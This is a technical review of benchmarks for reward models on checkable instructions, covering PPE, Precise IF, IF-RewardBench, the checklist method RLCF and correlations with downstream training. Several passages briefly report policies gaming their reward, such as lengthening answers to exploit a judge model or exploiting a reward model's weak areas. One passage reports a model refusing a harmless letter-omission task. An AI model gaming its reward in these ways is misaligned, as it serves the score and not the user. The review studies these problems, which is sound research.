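An answer can pass the verifier and still be worse than one that fails. Suppose a prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe without commas. One response is complete but contains a comma, and another has no commas but leaves out the mascarpone. PPE would label the second response correct, even though someone who wants to make tiramisu would choose the first.

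PPE relies on what Frick and colleagues call a general assumption that human experts would always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a wrong result usually ruins the answer. It is much less reasonable for IFEval, where "correct" means only that the response satisfies the constraint. Frick and colleagues add a sentence before each prompt saying that it is extremely important to follow all instructions exactly. This helps because it gives some indication that the user puts compliance first, but it also makes the prompts less like ordinary requests, in which users seldom say how much a constraint matters.

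Malik and colleagues write that it is unclear in advance whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good response that misses it. They therefore tried to keep such pairs out of the benchmark.

The researchers' main safeguard was to take all four answers to a prompt from the same language model. If the passing answer came from GPT-4o and the failing ones from a weaker model, a reward model could score well by favouring better writing, without checking the constraint. If the passing answer came from the weaker model, a reward model could lose credit for preferring an answer that really was better in other ways. Using a single source also keeps scores from being distorted by reward models' slight preference for text from the language model they were built from, which the researchers found in a separate experiment.

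Answers from the same model can still differ in quality, since a model can write a better recipe on one attempt than on another. Some constraints also worsen any answer that meets them, so the researchers removed the strictest word-level ones, including one that required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Finally, they checked every item by hand to make sure that compliance had not otherwise made the answer worse.

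PPE also takes each set of answers from a single model, mainly to imitate the choices a reward model faces during training, and this gives it some of the same protection. But it keeps all of IFEval's constraint types, and nobody checked whether the passing answers were as good as the failing ones. Some of the reward models' errors on PPE may therefore be cases where they correctly scored the better answer higher, though the published accuracies do not show how many.

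Precise IF's cleaner design keeps quality roughly equal within each set, so a high score shows that a reward model can detect a broken constraint when little else separates the answers. It does not show how much quality the reward model would sacrifice for compliance. Two reward models could both score 66% even if one penalized a stray comma only slightly and the other ranked any answer without commas above any answer with them. They would probably train very different policies.

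### IF-RewardBench

Both earlier tests use only constraints that a program can check, and both require only picking the best answer or the better of two. Wen and colleagues' benchmark, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, is meant to test whether a scorer can rank many answers to complicated instructions. They argue that ranking is closer to training, where an algorithm often compares several answers of varying quality.

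The 842 instructions average 5.4 constraints each. They include 393 single requests, 202 conversations with several turns, and 247 cases with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's. Some constraints concern numbers or format, while others concern style, content or a role the model has to play.

The benchmark also has constraints that sound checkable but are hard to check with a program. For example, with "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", counting the words is easy, but the program would first have to find the titles in the answer.

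For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers. Programs labelled the constraints that came with verification code. For the rest, two people judged each answer independently, and an inspector resolved disagreements. The researchers then applied a rule known as Pareto dominance. Let $j_{vk}$ be 1 if answer $v$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it does not. Answer $v$ beats answer $u$ only if

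$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k \quad\text{and}\quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose a user wants a recipe that is under 100 words, has no commas and uses a friendly tone. Answer P meets the word limit and avoids commas, Q meets only the word limit, and R has only the friendly tone. P beats Q because it meets every constraint Q meets and one more. P does not beat R, although it meets more constraints, because R has the friendly tone that P lacks. The rule does not depend on whether avoiding commas matters more than a friendly tone. The preference graph for an instruction has an arrow from the loser to the winner of every valid pair, with about 11 arrows on average.

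The rule compares constraints with each other but ignores writing quality, so the labelling problem returns. Wen and colleagues had two people inspect every pair. The inspectors removed pairs if the answers differed greatly in style or writing quality, if the losing answer was better written, or if both answers broke the same constraint but the loser broke it less badly. They kept only 71.2% of the pairs, which suggests that labels based on constraints alone need a good deal of cleaning, even when all the answers come from one model. The share removed does not measure how often quality and compliance conflict, because the inspectors removed pairs for several reasons.

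The benchmark measures agreement with the graphs by Kendall's correlation. If there are no ties, this is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0 corresponds to random scoring and 1 to a perfect ranking. The benchmark tests judge models in two ways. In constraint assessment, they mark whether an answer meets each item on a checklist. In overall assessment, they compare answers without a checklist. Conventional reward models can only do overall assessment, because they output one number for the whole answer.

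| Scorer | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | – | 0.124 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | – | 0.040 |

Even careful annotators do not reproduce the labels perfectly, as the human score shows. The dedicated reward models did far worse, all scoring below 0.2. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.133 means about 57% of the pairs are in the right order. Skywork, the best reward model on Precise IF, was only slightly better than chance here. Its ability to detect one broken constraint in a short prompt evidently does not extend to instructions with five or more constraints of different kinds.

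Part of the shortfall comes instead from conflicts between the system prompt and the user, which occur often in the benchmark that supplies about a fifth of the system-prompt cases. On those cases, Skywork's correlation was −0.489, so it mostly favoured answers that obeyed the user, while the labels favoured those that obeyed the system prompt. This is a mistake about which instruction takes priority, not a failure to notice what the answers did. Single requests have no such conflict, but Skywork's correlation on them was still only 0.153.

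The judges were weakest at finding violations. The benchmark reports one F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for constraints that answers met and another for constraints they broke. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.840 on the first and 0.251 on the second. A judge that replied "followed" every time would do slightly better on the first, at roughly 0.85, because the answers met 74.6% of all constraints. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Qwen2.5-72B on broken constraints, scoring 0.681, but remained below the human annotators' 0.744.

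### Why counting and exclusion are hard to score

None of these experiments breaks down a conventional reward model's errors by constraint type, so the explanation for its difficulties has to come from related evidence, much of it about language models that judge or write responses.

One likely cause is that language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *LARFT* (2026), a method for training models to write to a given length, converts the tokens back into ordinary text before a program counts the words. A verifier can count exactly this way, but a reward model has to estimate the count from the tokens and combine it with everything else about the answer in a single score.

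A reward model also has to learn what the checking program counts as a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), a study of how the wording of an instruction affects compliance, splits the text at every space and includes headings and formatting marks, so a dash with a space on either side counts as a word. Preference data would do little to teach a reward model this convention.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared generated checking code with judge models on the Peng et al. reward benchmark, a set of answer pairs from an earlier project by the same group. They called constraints on length, format and keywords "hard" and constraints on style and content "soft".

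| Method | Accuracy on hard constraints | Accuracy on soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Code and QwQ-32B together | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Many of these figures are below 50%, presumably because a method earns no credit when it gives both answers the same verdict. The researchers report that the judge did particularly badly on keywords and length, and suggest that a limited ability to count may be the reason. They did not test that explanation directly.

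Wen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with judges generally doing better on numerical and format constraints than on style or role-playing. Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Wen and colleagues used newer models and gave them a checklist, so the judges could consider a word limit separately from the rest of the answer. The judges in *VERIF* had to decide which of two answers followed the whole instruction better.

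Judges also seem to do better when they reason in writing before giving a verdict. When Wen and colleagues turned off this step in GLM-4.6, its correlation with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284. In *VERIF*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason in this way. Writing out its work lets a judge number the sentences one by one, which a conventional reward model cannot do.

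*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that most conventional reward models reached only about 70% accuracy on mathematical reasoning, while models that generate text exceeded 90%. The paper attributes the gap to the conventional models' reliance on statistical features. Mathematical reasoning differs from tasks like counting commas, but a similar gap might appear there because both can require several exact steps.

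Instructions to exclude something are difficult to score in their own way. A scorer can confirm that an answer includes the word "coffee" by finding it once, but must check every position to confirm that an answer has no commas. A single comma in a 300-word answer violates the instruction while barely changing the text, so a score that mostly tracks general quality would hardly change.

There is little direct evidence on how well models score exclusions, but models do have trouble with them when writing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* found that one negated wording of an instruction reduced compliance with exact word counts and required keywords, but had no clear effect when the target was a range of 8 to 12 words. A reward model reads the same instruction and may make errors because of the same wording, though judging a finished answer is a different task from writing one.

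*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shows that models fail in different ways when told to leave out a letter. GPT-5.2 failed this constraint 493 times, and in 443 of those failures it declined the task and used the forbidden letter in its explanation. In 156 of its 189 failures, Claude 4.6 Opus attempted the task but used the letter by mistake. A verifier marks both kinds of response as failures. If a benchmark used the refusals as its failing answers, a reward model could reject them for not attempting the task, without checking for the letter.

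Training probably matters as well. The preferred answer in a training pair rarely depends on a single constraint, so a reward model may get much of its ability to detect violations from the language model it is built on. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, replacing a base model with its instruction-tuned version raised the Precise IF score from 36.2% to 44.4% for both Llama and Qwen. Each gain is only 13 items out of 160, but chance is a less likely explanation when the same gain appears in two model families. Skywork's small model, which outputs a single number, scored 66.3%, well above the rest, so a reward model can detect broken constraints even when it reads an answer only once before scoring it.

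## Why checkable instructions became a standard downstream test

Benchmarks such as PPE and Precise IF test a reward model's scores directly, while downstream tests evaluate the answers the model selects or the policy trained with it. Checkable instructions are also common in downstream tests, though chat tests scored by judge models may be more common.

### How common the practice is

Fourteen papers from 2025 and 2026 show the range of this work. Malik and colleagues, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues in *RMB* (2025), built benchmarks for reward models and then examined whether the results carried over to downstream use. Two other papers concern training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI labelling to sort preference pairs, and *CleanRM* (2026) corrects for wrong labels.

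Five papers study generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. They are *PaTaRM* (2025), *R-Align* (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *EnGRICH* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) redesigns the reward model, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves it with feedback from the policy. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) trains the policy on the reward model's internal representation as well as its score. The last two papers replace the reward model with other scorers. Peng and colleagues combine code that checks answers with a judge model, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores answers against a list of requirements.

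The table shows the main downstream tests in each paper. An asterisk marks papers from a search for 2026 work on reward models that did not mention IFEval.

| Paper | Checkable instructions | Chat, scored by judge models | Mathematics, code and knowledge | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RMB* | – | Arena-Hard | MixEval, MixEval-Hard | AdvBench (safety) |
| Malik and colleagues | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K, MATH, BBH, PopQA, HumanEval+ | – |
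| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | – | Arena-Hard v1 and v2, MT-Bench, WildBench | – | – |
| Peng and colleagues | IFEval | – | – | Multi-IF, SysBench, FollowBench, CFBench (instruction following) |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* | IFEval | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | – | InFoBench, FollowBench (instruction following) |
| *PaTaRM* | IFEval | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | MATH-500, GSM8K | InFoBench |
| *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* | – | Arena-Hard v0.1, AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | – | – |
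| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback** | – | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500, HumanEval+ | – |
| *Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling** | IFEval | – | GSM8K, RACE, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, BBH, HumanEval | – |
| *R-Align** | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2, WildBench | AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench | MultiChallenge (conversation) |
| *The Flip Side of RLHF** | – | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 | – | – |
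| *CleanRM** | – | – | – | HarmBench, FFT, DAN (safety) |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models** | – | – | – | Elo ratings from comparisons between policies |
| Li and colleagues* | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500, HumanEval+ | – |

Seven of the fourteen papers use IFEval or IFBench, but that share is probably too high, since some papers are in the table because they use IFEval. The seven papers with an asterisk give a fairer picture. Three use IFEval or IFBench, four use chat tests with a judge model, and four use mathematics. The sample is very small, so three out of seven is compatible with a true share between about 10% and 82%. Checkable instructions are one of several common tests, and many researchers don't use them.

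The test's weight also varies between papers. *Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses IFEval as one of eight benchmarks, so a bad result on it would have little effect on the overall results. In Li and colleagues' policy-training experiment, it is one of three. They trained a small Qwen policy for 100 steps with each of four reward models. Training with their own reward model raised the policy's strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 84.8% to 87.1%, or 12 more prompts out of 541, while training with the other three lowered it by about a percentage point.

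### Cost and judge bias

Researchers want downstream tests because accuracy on labelled pairs can mislead. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes and found that a higher score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, did not always lead to a better result on Arena-Hard. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the reward model version that judged fixed pairs most accurately did not train the best policy.

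But every new reward model needs its own downstream test. *RMB* points out that such tests often need preferences from people or AI, and that the costs recur whenever a reward model or policy changes. The effect shows in the work of Malik and colleagues, who tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling but ran PPO training with only 17.

Human ratings add some expense to an evaluation, but mostly they add time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 preference labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, comparing ten policies with a baseline on each of IFEval's 541 prompts would take about two weeks and cost between $541 and $3,787, whereas IFEval's verifier gives its results in seconds. A company could use human ratings once, but not for every setting it tries during development.

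One reason to use a verifier instead of a judge model, which is also automatic, is that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model seemed to raise Arena-Hard scores mainly by making answers longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. To guard against such exploitation, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used four different judge models and checked that the better-scoring policy wrote shorter answers than the baseline.

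Judges also disagree with people fairly often. In *RMB*, GPT-4's preferences matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Part of that gap arises because people disagree with each other. When annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled pairs without AI tools, they matched the original human labels on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. There is much less room for disagreement about whether a response has the required word count.

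Mathematics problems also have exact answers, so they can be scored without judge bias. But they test whether a policy can solve problems, and a reward model for a chat assistant is meant to improve more than that. IFEval automatically checks responses to requests for essays, emails and poems, which are much closer to an assistant's usual tasks.

### From InstructGPT to the evaluation suites

By the time IFEval appeared, researchers were used to describing alignment in terms of instructions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with a reward model, was titled *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* and presented the method as a way to align language models with users' intentions. These intentions included implicit wishes, such as that the model stay truthful and avoid harm. The researchers evaluated the model with human ratings and separate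 tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

Later papers often keep the word "alignment" but use a narrower set of tests. *R-Align* calls its trained policies "aligned actors" and evaluates them on mathematics, science, code, conversation and IFBench. These results are useful, but none of the listed benchmarks is dedicated to testing safety.

Zhou and colleagues linked instruction following to safety when they introduced IFEval. They wrote that following instructions accurately matters "for the safety and reliability of their implementations", and that misunderstandings "might have dire results" in healthcare or autonomous systems. This is a better reason to care about instruction following than to trust IFEval as a safety test, because the benchmark contains no medical orders or commands to machines. Nobody has shown that models that follow instructions such as avoiding commas also read dosages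 correctly. The paper lists prompts closer to real applications as future work.

Evaluation suites then made IFEval easy to adopt. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, added it in 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI included it in the suite for its Tülu 3 models. A research group that runs such a suite gets an IFEval score even if it hasn't considered instruction following. *Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, for example, ran IFEval and seven other benchmarks through one toolkit, EvalScope. By mid-2025, Peng and colleagues had described IFEval as "the most commonly used dataset" among instruction-following benchmarks.

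Ready-made suites also come with default settings that may not suit every model. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains a policy together with its scoring criteria, used a suite that checked constraints on the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. An answer that followed an instruction to avoid commas could therefore fail because of a comma in the reasoning. The paper removed the reasoning and rescored its own method at 78.2 and a rival, EvoLM, at 77.6. Neither score is comparable with the one EvoLM had published.

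Public comparisons of commercial models now follow the same practice. Artificial Analysis measures instruction following using only IFBench's constraint scores, without rating how well the answers serve the requests. Readers could not tell this from the label "instruction following" alone.

### One program for training and testing

A verifier can also supply the reward during training, without further human labels. Pyatkin and colleagues trained policies this way in their IFBench experiments, and Peng and colleagues extended the method to softer constraints by averaging the results of code checks and a judge model.

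This encourages research groups to develop tests and rewards together. *AdvancedIF* (2025) introduces both a benchmark of complex instructions with human annotation and a trained verifier that scores answers for reinforcement learning. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) build explicit constraints into the reward model. A language model compares preferred and rejected answers and derives two kinds of criteria, "hard rules" for explicit constraints and "principles" for implicit qualities.

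A group that already has a verifier for training will almost inevitably test with one too, but a policy trained on similar instructions will probably improve on that test regardless of what else it has learned.

### The checklist paper

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* shows how these motives come together. It calls its method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). The idea is to break a request into yes-or-no requirements and score each one separately:

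1. Take 130,000 instructions from WildChat, after removing conversations that are toxic, not in English or longer than two turns.
2. Have four small models answer each instruction. Show the answers to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which lists the ways an answer could fail and gives each requirement a weight from 0 to 100.
3. Sample two answers from the policy. The 72B model rates each answer on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method takes the average.
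4. Where a program can check a requirement exactly, average its verdict (0 or 100) with the judge's rating.
5. Combine the requirements into one weighted score, keep the 40% of answer pairs that differ most on some requirement, and train the policy on them with DPO.

For requirement $i$ with weight $w_i$ and score $s_i$, the combined score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and match its tone.

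The verifier's result is only one part of the score, so a good answer can still score well if it breaks a constraint. The table shows the method applied to the earlier pair of tiramisu recipes, with invented ratings and equal weight for all three requirements.

| Requirement | Complete recipe with a comma | Incomplete recipe without commas |
|---|---|---|
| No commas (judge, program) | 30 (60, 0) | 90 (80, 100) |
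| Complete enough to cook from | 90 | 30 |
| Direct and in the right tone | 90 | 80 |
| **Combined score** | **70** | **67** |

Only the second recipe would pass IFEval, but RLCF's reward is slightly higher for the first. The reward therefore covers more than IFEval, which is one of the main tests of whether RLCF works.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs from several scorers, including two conventional reward models (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM) and the same 72B judge without a checklist. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 questions about whether the answer meets each requirement, while FollowBench adds constraints in five levels of difficulty.

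| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge alone | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, prompt-level loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
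| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

As the paper reports, RLCF is the only method that improved on every benchmark. On strict IFEval, though, the score rose only from 72.5% to 72.6%, a difference of one prompt. The loose score rose by 12 prompts, but the paper notes that its models' IFEval results vary moderately between training runs. The gains of 6.0 points on InFoBench and 3.9 points on FollowBench are more convincing.

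The Skywork-trained policy lost 4.5 points on IFEval's strict measure but gained 0.8 on the loose one. Many of its extra failures on the strict measure must therefore come from something the loose rule removes, such as bold text or a friendly first line. These failures would matter to a user who pastes the answer into another program, but not to most other users.

The comparison with the judge alone is good evidence that the checklist itself helps, because both methods use the same judge model. The comparison with the reward models is less even, because RLCF uses a 72B judge that rates every requirement 25 times, while the reward models have 27 or 8 billion parameters and run once. Grading the data took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, while training a policy on the results took three hours.

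The verifier programs contributed less than the paper's place in this literature might suggest. Without them, RLCF's FollowBench score fell only from 75.3 to 73.8, and its score on format constraints rose from 64.0 to 68.7. The programs seemed to help most with content constraints, where the score was 66.4 with them and 55.2 without. This is odd, since programs check content least well, and it may partly be noise. When the researchers started from the base model, which had no instruction training, leaving out the programs improved both FollowBench and Arena-Hard scores.

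The title's claim that checklists are "better than reward models" also depends on the choice of tests. Three of the five benchmarks measure whether answers meet stated requirements, which is what RLCF rewards. The two chat benchmarks are more independent of the method, and the Skywork-trained policy scored higher on both, by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. A reader who cared most about those two would conclude that the reward model worked better.

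*PaTaRM*, a later paper by other researchers, uses RLCF as a baseline and keeps the original paper's choice of tests, IFEval and InFoBench.

The results support the word "aligning" if it means following instructions more fully. They go somewhat beyond literal compliance, because InFoBench, FollowBench and the chat tests also cover content, style and general usefulness. All five benchmarks mainly measure helpfulness in the scheme of Askell and colleagues, and none is designed to test honesty or harm avoidance.

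The only safety result in the paper is for the scorer, not the trained policy. On RewardBench's safety pairs, where guessing would get 50%, the checklist scores picked the right answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. The paper says RLCF is "not designed as a substitute for safety alignment". The experiments do not show whether the trained policy became more or less safe. The researchers had filtered toxic conversations out of the training data, so RLCF had little chance to teach the policy how to handle them.

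## What the score predicts about a reward model's other effects

Judging a reward model by checkable instructions makes most sense if reward models that do well on them also do well elsewhere. Two of the benchmark projects tested this. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies and had members of the public vote on their answers, while Malik and colleagues compared benchmark scores with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO training.

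Both projects report correlations. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In Frick and colleagues' experiment, all nine policies started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differed only in the reward model that chose their DPO training pairs. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Another 500 came from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and 500 from MATH, a mathematics test.

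The researchers put the nine policies on the same website for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into Arena scores, ratings similar to those used in chess.

| Reward model | Accuracy on IFEval pairs | Accuracy on MATH pairs | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
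| Athene-RM-70B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1173 |
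| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1172 |

The top policy scored only 44 points above the bottom one, which means that voters would prefer it about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement.

IFEval accuracy was a poor guide to the votes. Nemotron had the second-highest accuracy but produced the lowest-rated policy, while Athene-RM-8B had the second-lowest accuracy and produced the second-best policy. For accuracies $x_i$ and Arena scores $y_i$, the correlation is

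$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For IFEval this gives 0.723 / (0.0927 × 49.3), or about 0.16. For MATH it gives 4.83 / (0.130 × 49.3), or about 0.75. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

| Reward model's accuracy on | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| MATH | 0.75 |
| Human preferences, all prompts | 0.71 |
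| Human preferences, instruction-following prompts | 0.64 |
| Average of the five automatically graded tests | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.49 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 0.41 |
| IFEval | 0.16 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.15 |

The paper's chart shows correlations between rankings rather than scores, so its values may differ from these. Ranking the nine models from the same tables gives a correlation of about 0.01 for IFEval and 0.81 for MATH. This agrees with the paper's conclusion that mathematics was the best single predictor among the automatically graded tests.

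Nine points are very few for this comparison. The usual 95% intervals overlap widely, running from −0.57 to 0.74 for IFEval and from 0.17 to 0.94 for MATH. Leaving out Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B alone changes the IFEval correlation from 0.16 to −0.17. The published accuracies are rounded to two decimals. Using the AUC values, which have three, gives correlations of 0.22 for IFEval and 0.52 for MATH, a much smaller gap. The data therefore give no sign that IFEval accuracy predicts the votes well, but they don't rule out some predictive value.

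Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human preferences predicts the votes better than the automatically graded tests do, because correct answers and preferred answers sometimes differ. The recalculated figures support this for the average of the five tests (0.71 for human preferences against 0.60), though MATH alone predicted the votes slightly better than human preferences did.

On instruction-following prompts, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with the Arena scores when people decided which answer was better, but 0.16 when IFEval's verifier decided. This suggests that the weak result has more to do with how the verifier labels answers than with instruction following as a topic. The comparison is imperfect, however, because people chose between answers from different language models, while the verifier chose between answers from the same model.

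The researchers also calculated Arena scores adjusted for length and formatting. IFEval's correlation with those scores is 0.18, so voters' taste for long or heavily formatted answers does not explain the weak result either.

A reward model's weakest areas seemed to matter more than its average. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its lower results across categories of human preference data. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark has 12 metrics and 12 domains, and with only nine policies some combinations will correlate strongly by chance.

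### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

The best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues covered far more reward models, 113 in total. They all chose among the same answers, generated by Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tülu trained on example answers but not on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests: two on mathematics and one each on programming, reasoning, factual recall (PopQA), chat and instruction following (IFEval).

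The average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests. Of the benchmark's six subsets, Factuality was the best predictor, and Math predicted results in mathematics and programming particularly well.

IFEval and PopQA correlated less with RewardBench 2 than the other downstream tests did. They also correlated less with those other tests, so the cause is probably not a flaw specific to RewardBench 2. A reward model that picks good answers to mathematics problems usually picks good code as well, but its performance on mathematics is a weaker predictor of whether it will pick the answer with the right number of paragraphs.

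These results depended on the language model. The researchers also tried stronger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but more of these models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had less to choose between. With the stronger models, the downstream tests no longer correlated well even with each other. The strong overall relationship therefore holds for a fairly weak model whose answers vary a lot in quality, and may not hold for the models a company would deploy.

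### The same reward models in PPO training

The relationship changed when Malik and colleagues used reward models for training. They ran PPO on Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version of Tülu trained with DPO on comparable data averaged 60.3. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. "Skywork" and "Tülu" in the second column are two collections of preference data.

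| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tülu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, less suitable settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
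| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models were built on versions of Tülu and trained on data that included Tülu's preference prompts, which the PPO runs also used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a certain level, a better benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, such as the one trained on flipped labels.

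The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the policy. It was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, so two downstream tests of the same reward model can produce opposite results.

Malik and colleagues attribute this failure to lineage, meaning the series of models a model descends from. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model, but the Allen Institute and Meta trained them further in different ways. All three reward models built on Llama Instruct did poorly in PPO, with averages from 54.5 to 56.4. The gap remained when the researchers repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A mismatch in training prompts lowered scores less. Two reward models built on Tülu but trained only on Skywork data gave averages of 57.0 and 58.5.

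The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO averages, calculated from the published results, depends heavily on which reward models a researcher includes. It is 0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three worst, whose training data had deliberately flipped labels. For the remaining 14, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 is 0.66. The negative correlation mostly reflects the Llama-based models, which had high benchmark scores and poor PPO results, so it does not mean that better benchmark scores generally harm training.

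Scores on checkable instructions would not have predicted policy performance any better. One Llama-based reward model scored 45.0% on Precise IF, and its policy averaged 56.4. A Tülu-based model scored 31.2%, not clearly above chance, but its policy had a higher average of 60.2.

The evidence for the lineage effect comes from a single starting policy. In the voting experiment, matching the policy's lineage did not guarantee success. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is Llama-based, like the policy, but did not improve it, while InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from another model family and produced the third-best policy. A mismatch may be more harmful under PPO, where the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes, than in that experiment, which used DPO on answers written in advance.

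Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including PPE and the original RewardBench. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Why the right order is not enough for training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why the spread of the scores matters for training as well as their order. PPO and similar methods make answers more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. If all the answers a policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

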